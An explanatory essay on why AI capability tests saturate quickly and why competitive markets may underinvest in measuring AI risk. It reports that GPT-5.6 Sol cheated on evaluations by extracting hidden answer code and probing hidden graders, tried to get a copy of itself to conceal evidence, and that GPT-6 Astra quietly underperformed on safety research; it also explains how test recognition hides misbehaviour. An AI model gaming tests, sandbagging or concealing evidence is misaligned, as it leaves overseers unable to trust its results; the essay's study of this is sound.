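The first four figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. The correction doesn't explain why the intervals widened at the top. The upper end is less than three times the lower for o3, but 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026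 was real or a statistical artefact.

The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals nearly 11 months of progress. METR said such measurements were unstable and stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

Estimates are uncertain even in the well-covered part of the range. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. METR also found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons.

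Other suites have had the same trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to measure what a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.5 saturated four of them, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten. Those high scores made the usual curve a poor fit, so the paper gives only a rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon.

### When cheating decides the score

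METR next could not decide what counted as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested under a non-disclosure agreement, cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it.

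METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

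Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hole in the test is itself a relevant skill for someone worried about hacking. Either way, the model's willingness to cheat changes its score, so the score reflects tendency as well as ability.

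### How long does a test last?

The life of a test follows from the growth of the horizon. If the horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *D* months, then after *T* months it is *h* × 2^(*T*/*D*). The suite is saturated when this reaches the ceiling *H*, which gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Suppose models start with a horizon of two hours, the suite has enough tasks up to 16 hours, and horizons double every four months. Then *H*/*h* is 8, so the suite lasts three doublings, or 12 months. If the designers make the longest tasks 32 hours instead, the suite lasts 16 months. This doubles the work for the people who time those tasks but adds only four months. To last 24 months, the suite would need tasks of 128 hours, each more than three weeks of full-time work.

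METR's suite roughly fits the formula. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, and METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. With a ceiling of 16 hours, the suite should have lasted about 140 days from 19 December 2025, when METR first published a figure for that model. That period ended on 8 May 2026, the day METR posted its warning. The match is this exact only by luck, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 allows anything from 35 to 221 days. The result also depends on which doubling time is used. METR's figure is 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023.

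The formula also assumes that the suite is ready on the day its designers choose the ceiling. If they need *B* months to build it, its useful life is *T* − *B*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already mentions work on longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the version released in January "nearly saturated". On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a further extended suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

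Work on longer tasks had been going on for about a year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Designers who spend a year building a suite of tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage will therefore find it saturated on the day they release it. They have to aim for much longer tasks, but they have no model to try those tasks on and hardly any people to time doing them.

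METR published new results in November, six and a half months after its warning in May. The lag is unusually clear in this case because both dates are public and come from the same organisation. At the start of September, METR's main time-horizon page still had no estimate newer than May's. If horizons kept growing at the earlier pace, they roughly tripled while they were beyond the range of the standard test.

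### What a harder test costs

The cost of timing people on a task rises in proportion to the task's length. In another study, METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work. At that rate, three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $144,000 if the tasks take 16 hours and about $1.15 million if they take 128. The actual cost would be higher because METR also has to pay people who fail. With a four-month doubling time, each extra year that a test stays useful multiplies this part of the cost by eight. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has 30 people and gets most of its money from private philanthropies.

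METR can avoid most of that expense by estimating how long a task would take instead of paying people to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. But the horizon then depends on estimated rather than measured completion times.

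A software flaw loses its value for hacking tests once somebody publishes it, because a model may then know the answer from its training data. Unpublished flaws are expensive, and one evaluator has priced them at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Realistic hacking tests also need strong isolation, as the breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026 showed.

Running a test takes less work than building one but is still slow. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, which in theory take a day. In practice, software breaks and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. That is hard to fit in when developers are shortening the time they allow for testing.

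AI has sped up programming, but models are still better at completing tests than at designing them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models improve at designing tests, the time needed to build one could fall sharply.

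Benchmarks saturate so fast partly because testers and developers both like tasks that a program can grade. Testers like them because automatic grading is cheap and consistent, and developers like them because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check success. The easiest tests to build therefore often measure the skills that are easiest to train. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are unrealistic and cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. For example, METR's tasks involve no other agents, and few of them punish mistakes. The tasks can still show that one model is much better than another, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. But the objection does suggest that messier tests would last longer.

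Testers can also use a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews and an AI model's estimates to work out that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work. Six models then worked on the problem, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best models achieved real gains of 1% to 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older ones turned out to be noise.

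No model can get full marks on a test scored on speed, because a faster result is always possible, up to physical limits. The test may still become less informative as the easy improvements run out. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and one programming contest can't replace 228 varied tasks.

### The British institute's hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute has seen its hacking tests go out of date in the same way. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. At that rate, a test whose longest tasks were eight times as long as those models could complete would last about 14 months.

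The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help. The institute had hardened this network and not planted any way in, so both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. The price of one unpublished flaw, at the lower figure, would pay for almost 300 such runs.

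The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. The result shows that the institute needs a harder test, not that either model could defeat a company with an alert security team.

GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on the same network. A tester who counted only complete successes would have seen the network go from too hard to too easy between one OpenAI generation and the next, with no warning. METR's suite has tasks of every length from seconds to a day, so testers can at least see models approaching the ceiling before they reach it. Recording how far each model gets into a network can serve the same purpose.

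### Models that recognise a test

A test of tendency can go out of date without anyone getting full marks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will observe

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

If the next model recognises 96% of tests and is otherwise the same, the published rate will fall by four-fifths, to 0.2%, but users will be no safer. Growing evaluation awareness can therefore look like progress, whereas saturation is easy to spot in the scores.

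In practice, a model may recognise a test and misbehave anyway. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation, yet the model cheated fairly openly. Artificial tests contain many clues that they are tests, such as neat instructions and self-contained problems, and more capable models will probably notice more of them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, added a caveat about evaluation awareness to its results for GPT-6 Astra.

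METR took some comfort from how visible Sol's misbehaviour was. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch the model cheating and hiding the evidence, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because training might have taught it to escape detection.

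Good results then become suspicious too, which is the concealment problem Seth and Sankarapu raised. METR's approach is to examine how the developer trained and monitored the model, including whether the developer avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. But that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

Hidden behaviour can also distort ability scores. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it was doing so.

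### What a saturated test is still good for

A model that completes nearly every task in a suite is at least as capable as the suite can measure. Its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous in that area, and this is enough for some decisions. The AI Security Institute considers its December result to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections accordingly, without needing to know how far above the threshold the model was.

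A saturated test is much less useful when the dangerous threshold lies above the highest level the test can measure. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but its own suite had produced the three incompatible estimates. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model could not. The conclusion was probably right, but it did not rest on an independent measurement.

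METR's suite is also still useful for other purposes. The Decoder reports that METR thinks the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current leaders. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the graph isn't "broken", because only the 50% measure has reached its limit and plenty of headroom remains at 80% or 95%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. Marcus is right that this leaves headroom below the 16-hour ceiling, but by the formula it amounts to two doublings, or about eight months. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the headroom was nearly gone by December.

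The 80% horizon is not always the better measure of risk, because an employer wants work that is right almost every time, while an attacker may need only one success and can often try again. But repeated attempts help less than a simple calculation would suggest, because a model may fail at some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did. Measuring 99% reliability would require many more tasks, according to METR, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

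A test suite can also saturate long before models can do the work it represents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real internal research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. These rates are well below what a 16-hour horizon would imply. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on internal tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long.

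Part of that discrepancy arises because METR compares its times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee might take one hour to do a job that takes the newcomer eight. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, and the agents it tests do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI ability.

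In late 2026, AI models still had plenty of room to improve on tests based on real work, and people keep bringing new problems that can serve as new tasks. But outsiders can't repeat a test that consists of OpenAI's internal projects. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, so a flat success rate could hide rapid improvement.

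## Why might a competitive market invest too little in measuring risk?

Tests that go out of date within months have to be replaced repeatedly, and a company in a competitive market will pay for this only if it expects something in return. If companies and customers knew exactly how much harm each product would do, and markets otherwise worked well, companies would invest as much in safety as society wanted. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from this standard result and ask how far AI departs from it.

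Economists have several explanations for why a real market would fall short. Each is a model of what a company would do if it cared only about profit and certain other assumptions held. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, because the people who run and staff them care whether their products hurt anyone. They use the assumption as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as driven by profit can help make them so. Only evidence of how companies actually behave can show whether the models' predictions are right.

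### Harm to other people

A profit-seeking company compares the cost of a test with the losses it would save the company. If the harm would fall on strangers who can't make the company pay, preventing it adds nothing to profit. Askell and colleagues expect this problem, called an externality, to be common in AI. For example, when a court buys software that predicts reoffending, the software's biases harm defendants, who had no say in the purchase. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to any one company, and some may fall on future generations, who can't sue or take their business elsewhere.

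The model assumes that neither the law nor public anger makes a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers, so it predicts that companies will test most for harms to their customers and least for harms to everyone else. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, 71% of organisations said they were working to reduce inaccuracy, and only 11% said they were working to reduce job losses. This fits the prediction, but inaccuracy is also much easier to test for.

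The problem gets worse when many developers each add a little risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in marginal risk from successive models with downloadable weights can add up to a substantial increase. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model changes little, and none has much reason to measure the total.

Liability and fines weaken the externality by turning other people's losses into the company's own. The externality is also weaker when a harm reaches much of the population, because the company's customers will be among those harmed. Companies sometimes ask for rules themselves. In 2018 Microsoft called for regulation that would make every seller of facial recognition invest in reducing its risks. A company might well want such rules if it would like to be careful but would lose too much business by being the only careful one.

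### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

Even a law that made companies pay for all the harm they caused would not fully solve the problem, because some harms are larger than any company. Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion and its new model might cause $5 trillion of harm. More testing would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points but would delay the release, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected benefits are:

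to society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

to the company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The testing is worth $3 billion more to society than it costs. But the company would lose $1 billion by doing it, because its owners can lose no more than the $1 trillion the company is worth. The company would have to be worth at least $2 trillion for the testing to pay for itself. If the possible harm were $800 billion, the company could pay for all of it and would value the testing exactly as society does.

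This model therefore predicts that a large, solvent company will test adequately for moderate harms and too little for catastrophes. Askell and colleagues make the same point briefly: a company whose losses stop at its ability to pay may give too little weight to the most extreme risks. A start-up worth $10 billion would value the same 0.1-point reduction at only $10 million. (A delay would probably cost the start-up less too, so being small doesn't automatically make a company more reckless.)

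The calculation assumes that people in the company can lose only the value of the owners' shares. Executives and engineers would also live through the catastrophe or die in it, which could easily matter more to them than the share price. Compulsory insurance could give insurers a financial stake in preventing harm, although a large enough harm would exceed what any insurer could cover. Askell and colleagues think that, for catastrophes, rules applied before a release may work better than lawsuits afterwards.

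The example also assumes that everyone knows the 0.1-point figure, but nobody can measure such a number well. If the true reduction were ten times larger, the testing would be worth $10 billion to the company, which would pay for it. If it were ten times smaller, the testing would be worth only $500 million to society, and nobody should pay $2 billion for it. With tenfold uncertainty either way, an outsider could not easily tell whether a company that declines to test is responding to a bad incentive or to bad science.

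### Rivals can use a good test for free

Once a developer publishes a test, its rivals can run it without paying to design it. Suppose a new test costs $10 million to build and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but none would build it alone, and each would rather wait for another to build it. Economists call this kind of test a public good.

If the benefits of a test are spread fairly evenly and its builder can't charge for it, companies are likely to underspend on general methods, such as ways to stop models recognising tests, and spend more on tests that fit only their own products. They are also likely to keep some useful tests private, which protects their investment but prevents outsiders from comparing one company's models with another's.

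*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a similar problem in the supply chain. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training. An agency's training helps only that agency, while the provider's helps all of them. But the provider earns its return through fees negotiated with each agency and receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy's analysis is about training and leaves out catastrophic risks, but a provider that pays for better tests faces much the same problem.

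A market can avoid this underinvestment if one company benefits enough to pay for a test alone. If one of the five developers stood to save $12 million, it would build the test for itself and the others would benefit for free. Companies can also share the cost, and Askell and colleagues recommend that they work together on common research problems. Philanthropists can pay instead, as they do for most of METR's work. A developer may also gain by giving a test away, since a popular test brings prestige and the developer can choose one on which its own models do well.

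### Buyers cannot see safety

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published "The Market for 'Lemons'", about what happens when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars, but the argument also works for AI models. Suppose that half the models on sale are safe and half are not, and that buyers can't tell which is which. They would pay $120 for a safe one and $80 for an unsafe one, so they offer the average, $100. A safe model costs $110 to provide and an unsafe one $70. Careful developers lose $10 on every sale, so they either leave the market or stop being careful. Buyers eventually realise that only unsafe models are left and pay $80. Safe models are no longer sold, even though buyers would have paid $120 for something that cost $110.

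Companies can be expected to compete on what buyers can check for themselves, such as price, speed and everyday accuracy, and to neglect the rest even when buyers care about it. Askell and colleagues think this applies well to AI, because customers have little hope of judging the safety of a complex neural network. Customers can't safely wait to see which systems fail, because some failures are irreversible.

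Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. AI developers often don't know how safe their models are. This leaves them with less to hide from buyers, but it also makes it harder for a careful developer to show that its model is safe.

A developer with good results has a reason to publish them. The developer with the second-best results then has a reason to publish too, so as not to look worse than it is, and so on until buyers assume the worst of any developer that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that it can stall because a silent company may not have run the test, so buyers can't treat silence as an admission of bad results. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of buyers who always assume a product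 is safe will also raise companies' profits and reduce their incentive to disclose.

Reputation helps when customers buy repeatedly and can see what went wrong. Law firms will soon stop using a chatbot that invents court cases. But few customers will ever see a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, so they have almost no evidence about such failures when they choose their next supplier. Reputation should therefore encourage companies to test for common, visible faults but do little to make them test for rare ones.

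Competition can raise spending on safety when customers can see the faults. In Tsoy's model, competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A safer chatbot has fewer costly accidents, so its owner can take sales from rivals, and each rival has the same reason to improve. This result depends on each business bearing the cost of its own accidents. It is a good reason to expect AI companies to work hard on reliability without being forced to, but it does not extend to harms that customers never notice.

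### When it pays not to look

A company may not want to know the result of a test. A bad enough result can trigger burdensome duties under the company's own safety framework, and it may also be used as evidence in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice to companies on the dangers of writing things down, in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw and later implicates the company. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided by a California appeal court in 1981, as a case that Ford lost partly because of its internal communications about risk.

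Reporting a danger to the government can also be risky. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that people who find dangerous abilities in a model may face enforcement action for producing the results. When the paper came out, employees of US AI companies and the evaluators they hired had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Polinsky and Shavell show that forcing companies to publish their risk findings can make this underinvestment worse. In their model, a company can pay to find out how risky its product is. Suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company will earn $25 million if buyers know the product is safe, $9 million if they know it is risky, and $16 million if they don't know which it is and treat it as average.

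If the law requires disclosure, a company that tests can expect to earn (25 + 9)/2 = $17 million, only $1 million more than if it had not tested. If the company may hide bad results, and buyers still assume that an undisclosed risk is average, it can expect (25 + 16)/2 = $20.5 million, a gain of $4.5 million. A $3 million test is therefore worth running only if the company may hide the result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure reveals more good results, but it leaves buyers of risky products uninformed.

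The conflict disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product does even if it took reasonable care. Buyers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to worry about the risk, so bad news no longer drives them away. The company still wants to know the risk, because its price has to cover the expected payments. The conflict remains under a negligence rule, where only careless companies pay. Strict liability also removes the conflict only if the company can pay in full, so the difficulty with the $5 trillion harm remains.

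Another remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators knew which tests to order, but they doubt that regulators know enough. They give the example of US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. Casper and colleagues are more optimistic. They want governments to require risk assessments, including independent ones, and to let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its rivals. A company with thin records would then look worse in court than one that had found problems and dealt with them. That seems a real improvement on a system that rewards ignorance, but choosing the right tests is even harder for AI, because a test named in a regulation may be out of date before the regulation takes effect.

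If companies have a strong incentive not to look for risks, they should avoid tests that might show a model has crossed a threshold, run easy tests instead, and discuss the worst possibilities aloud rather than in writing. In May 2025, Anthropic decided to add safeguards after tests for help with biological weapons were inconclusive, which is evidence against the strongest form of this prediction. Not testing can also be expensive, since a company that finds a fault after release may have to withdraw a product that people already depend on.

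### Two companies in a race

Careful testing takes time, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. In the table, two companies each choose between testing thoroughly and rushing. The figures are invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests thoroughly** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

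A earns more by rushing whether B tests (8 instead of 6) or rushes (3 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested. These payoffs don't include any resulting harm, which the public bears.

Askell and colleagues use a table of this kind to work out when cooperation holds. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will test. A will test if

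6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

No value of *p* satisfies this, so trust alone can't help. But suppose that fines or lost customers reduce the profit from rushing alone from 8 to 5. The condition becomes

6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is more than two-thirds. A will now test if it is reasonably confident that B will too. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger reward when both companies are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse outcome when both rush.

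In the table, the companies choose once, at the same time, and cannot change their choice later. Real companies interact repeatedly and can respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, which usually makes cooperation easier. They can also invest a little more or less in testing, and may misread what a rival is doing. The advantage of being first may be small, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues say their analysis applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

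They also argue that drug companies, which have a lot to gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have together set a minimum standard. Industries can sometimes set part of that standard themselves. US nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better record than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

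### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of an AI race is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four other variables:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by cutting corners.
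- *s* is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best given what the others do. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, that level is

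*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if *µ* is at least *en*

More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
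| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. One could check this prediction by seeing whether companies test less when a rival is close behind and more when they are comfortably ahead. Extra teams don't always add danger. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams make it likelier that a strong one wins, and strong teams have less need to skip precautions.

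The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with a single finish line, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how much safety it is giving up, which teams would need better measurement to know.

### Can companies slow down by themselves?

The finding about information matters for measurement because companies can learn from ability tests how close their rivals are. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. In its model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If companies can hide new abilities until release, one can build a large lead before the other responds, which makes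 it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly.

The models' results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and react. AI companies seem to behave more like the latter, so openness about abilities probably does more good than harm, at least where companies can respond quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that profit-seeking companies race when the shared danger is low and hold back when it is high, even without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what the companies expect of each other. Measurement therefore matters beyond any single release decision, because companies can respond only to a danger they believe in. If the true danger is high but the tests are too weak to show it, companies may race when better evidence would have led them to slow down.

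Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality. The model follows three companies from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Averaged over two ways of calculating it, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk. The rest comes from the externality, because each company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds.

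The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%. The split is therefore an illustration, but two other results are more interesting for their direction. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. When Gan makes every company raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the companies race faster in response. The risk still falls to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had kept to their old speed. Better tests could have a similar side effect if they made companies confident enough to race faster.

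### What 272 experts think of the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own, over three rounds from September to November 2025. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states in an AI race rush out unsafe systems.

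The experts rated the severity of the risk from racing at 3.49 out of 5 if organisations and governments carried on as before, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. In that scenario, they gave racing a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, they put the chance at about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may think racing is unusually fixable, although Saeri and colleagues note that a high estimate also has more room to fall.

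The experts also judged that users and the wider public were most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose models and governments were most responsible for addressing them. This roughly matches the separation in the externality model between those who cause harm and those who suffer it.

These are opinions, and they probably lean towards concern because experts chose which risks they knew enough to rate, and people who specialise in a danger tend to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The researchers also left the countermeasures vague, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

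The definition of catastrophe was also broad, and included not only more than a million deaths but also more than $100 billion in financial losses. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a $100 billion loss, so ordinary liability for some of the outcomes the experts called catastrophic could still give a large developer a strong reason to test.

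## What do AI developers test, spend and publish in practice?

AI developers publish a lot of safety research and build many of the tests that other people use. They publish much less about how their products affect people after release, and very little about what they spend on safety. The economic models predict some of this pattern, but a company may also publish little about a risk because the risk is hard to study, or because it keeps its results private.

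Most universities have no AI product to protect, so if they neglect the same subjects as companies do, commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. It is harder to rule out that companies study these subjects in secret, because outsiders can count only what companies publish.

### Safety research that also sells products

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to one of 11 subjects, then asked how work on each subject would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table shows seven of the subjects.

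| Subject | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training with better human feedback | 31 | Chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators, but a failed test looks bad |
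| Building simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | May bring regulation and legal liability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Failures are hard to blame on any one company |
| Controlling models that may have harmful aims | 0 | Adds little to a product's usefulness |

The most popular subject serves both safety and sales. Researchers first developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Research on misbehaving models is less attractive commercially because it can create legal evidence against the company.

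Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep developing evaluations, because a company that writes its own tests can shape what regulators later ask for. But the company also has a reason to make the tests easy to pass.

The match between companies' incentives and their papers suggests that incentives influence what they publish, but the same researchers counted the papers and judged the incentives, and one can usually find a commercial reason for whatever a company does. Some of Anthropic's work is also an exception to the pattern. The company wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect its values and history, and its researchers pioneered the study of deliberately misbehaving models. The count of zero papers on interactions between AI systems is partly an artefact of the search, which missed relevant work by DeepMind.

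Some of the gaps also exist because the work is difficult. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect "safety by design", which includes attempts to build AI with mathematical proofs of safety. Such proofs would be commercially valuable, but no one knows how to produce them for a large model. Companies' priorities can also change. By 2026, Anthropic was letting a METR researcher play the part of a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring, a kind of control work that had no papers in 2024.

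### Research on everyday use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger sample for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were written at the same three companies, as well as at Meta, Microsoft and six US universities. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", then had an OpenAI language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight subjects.

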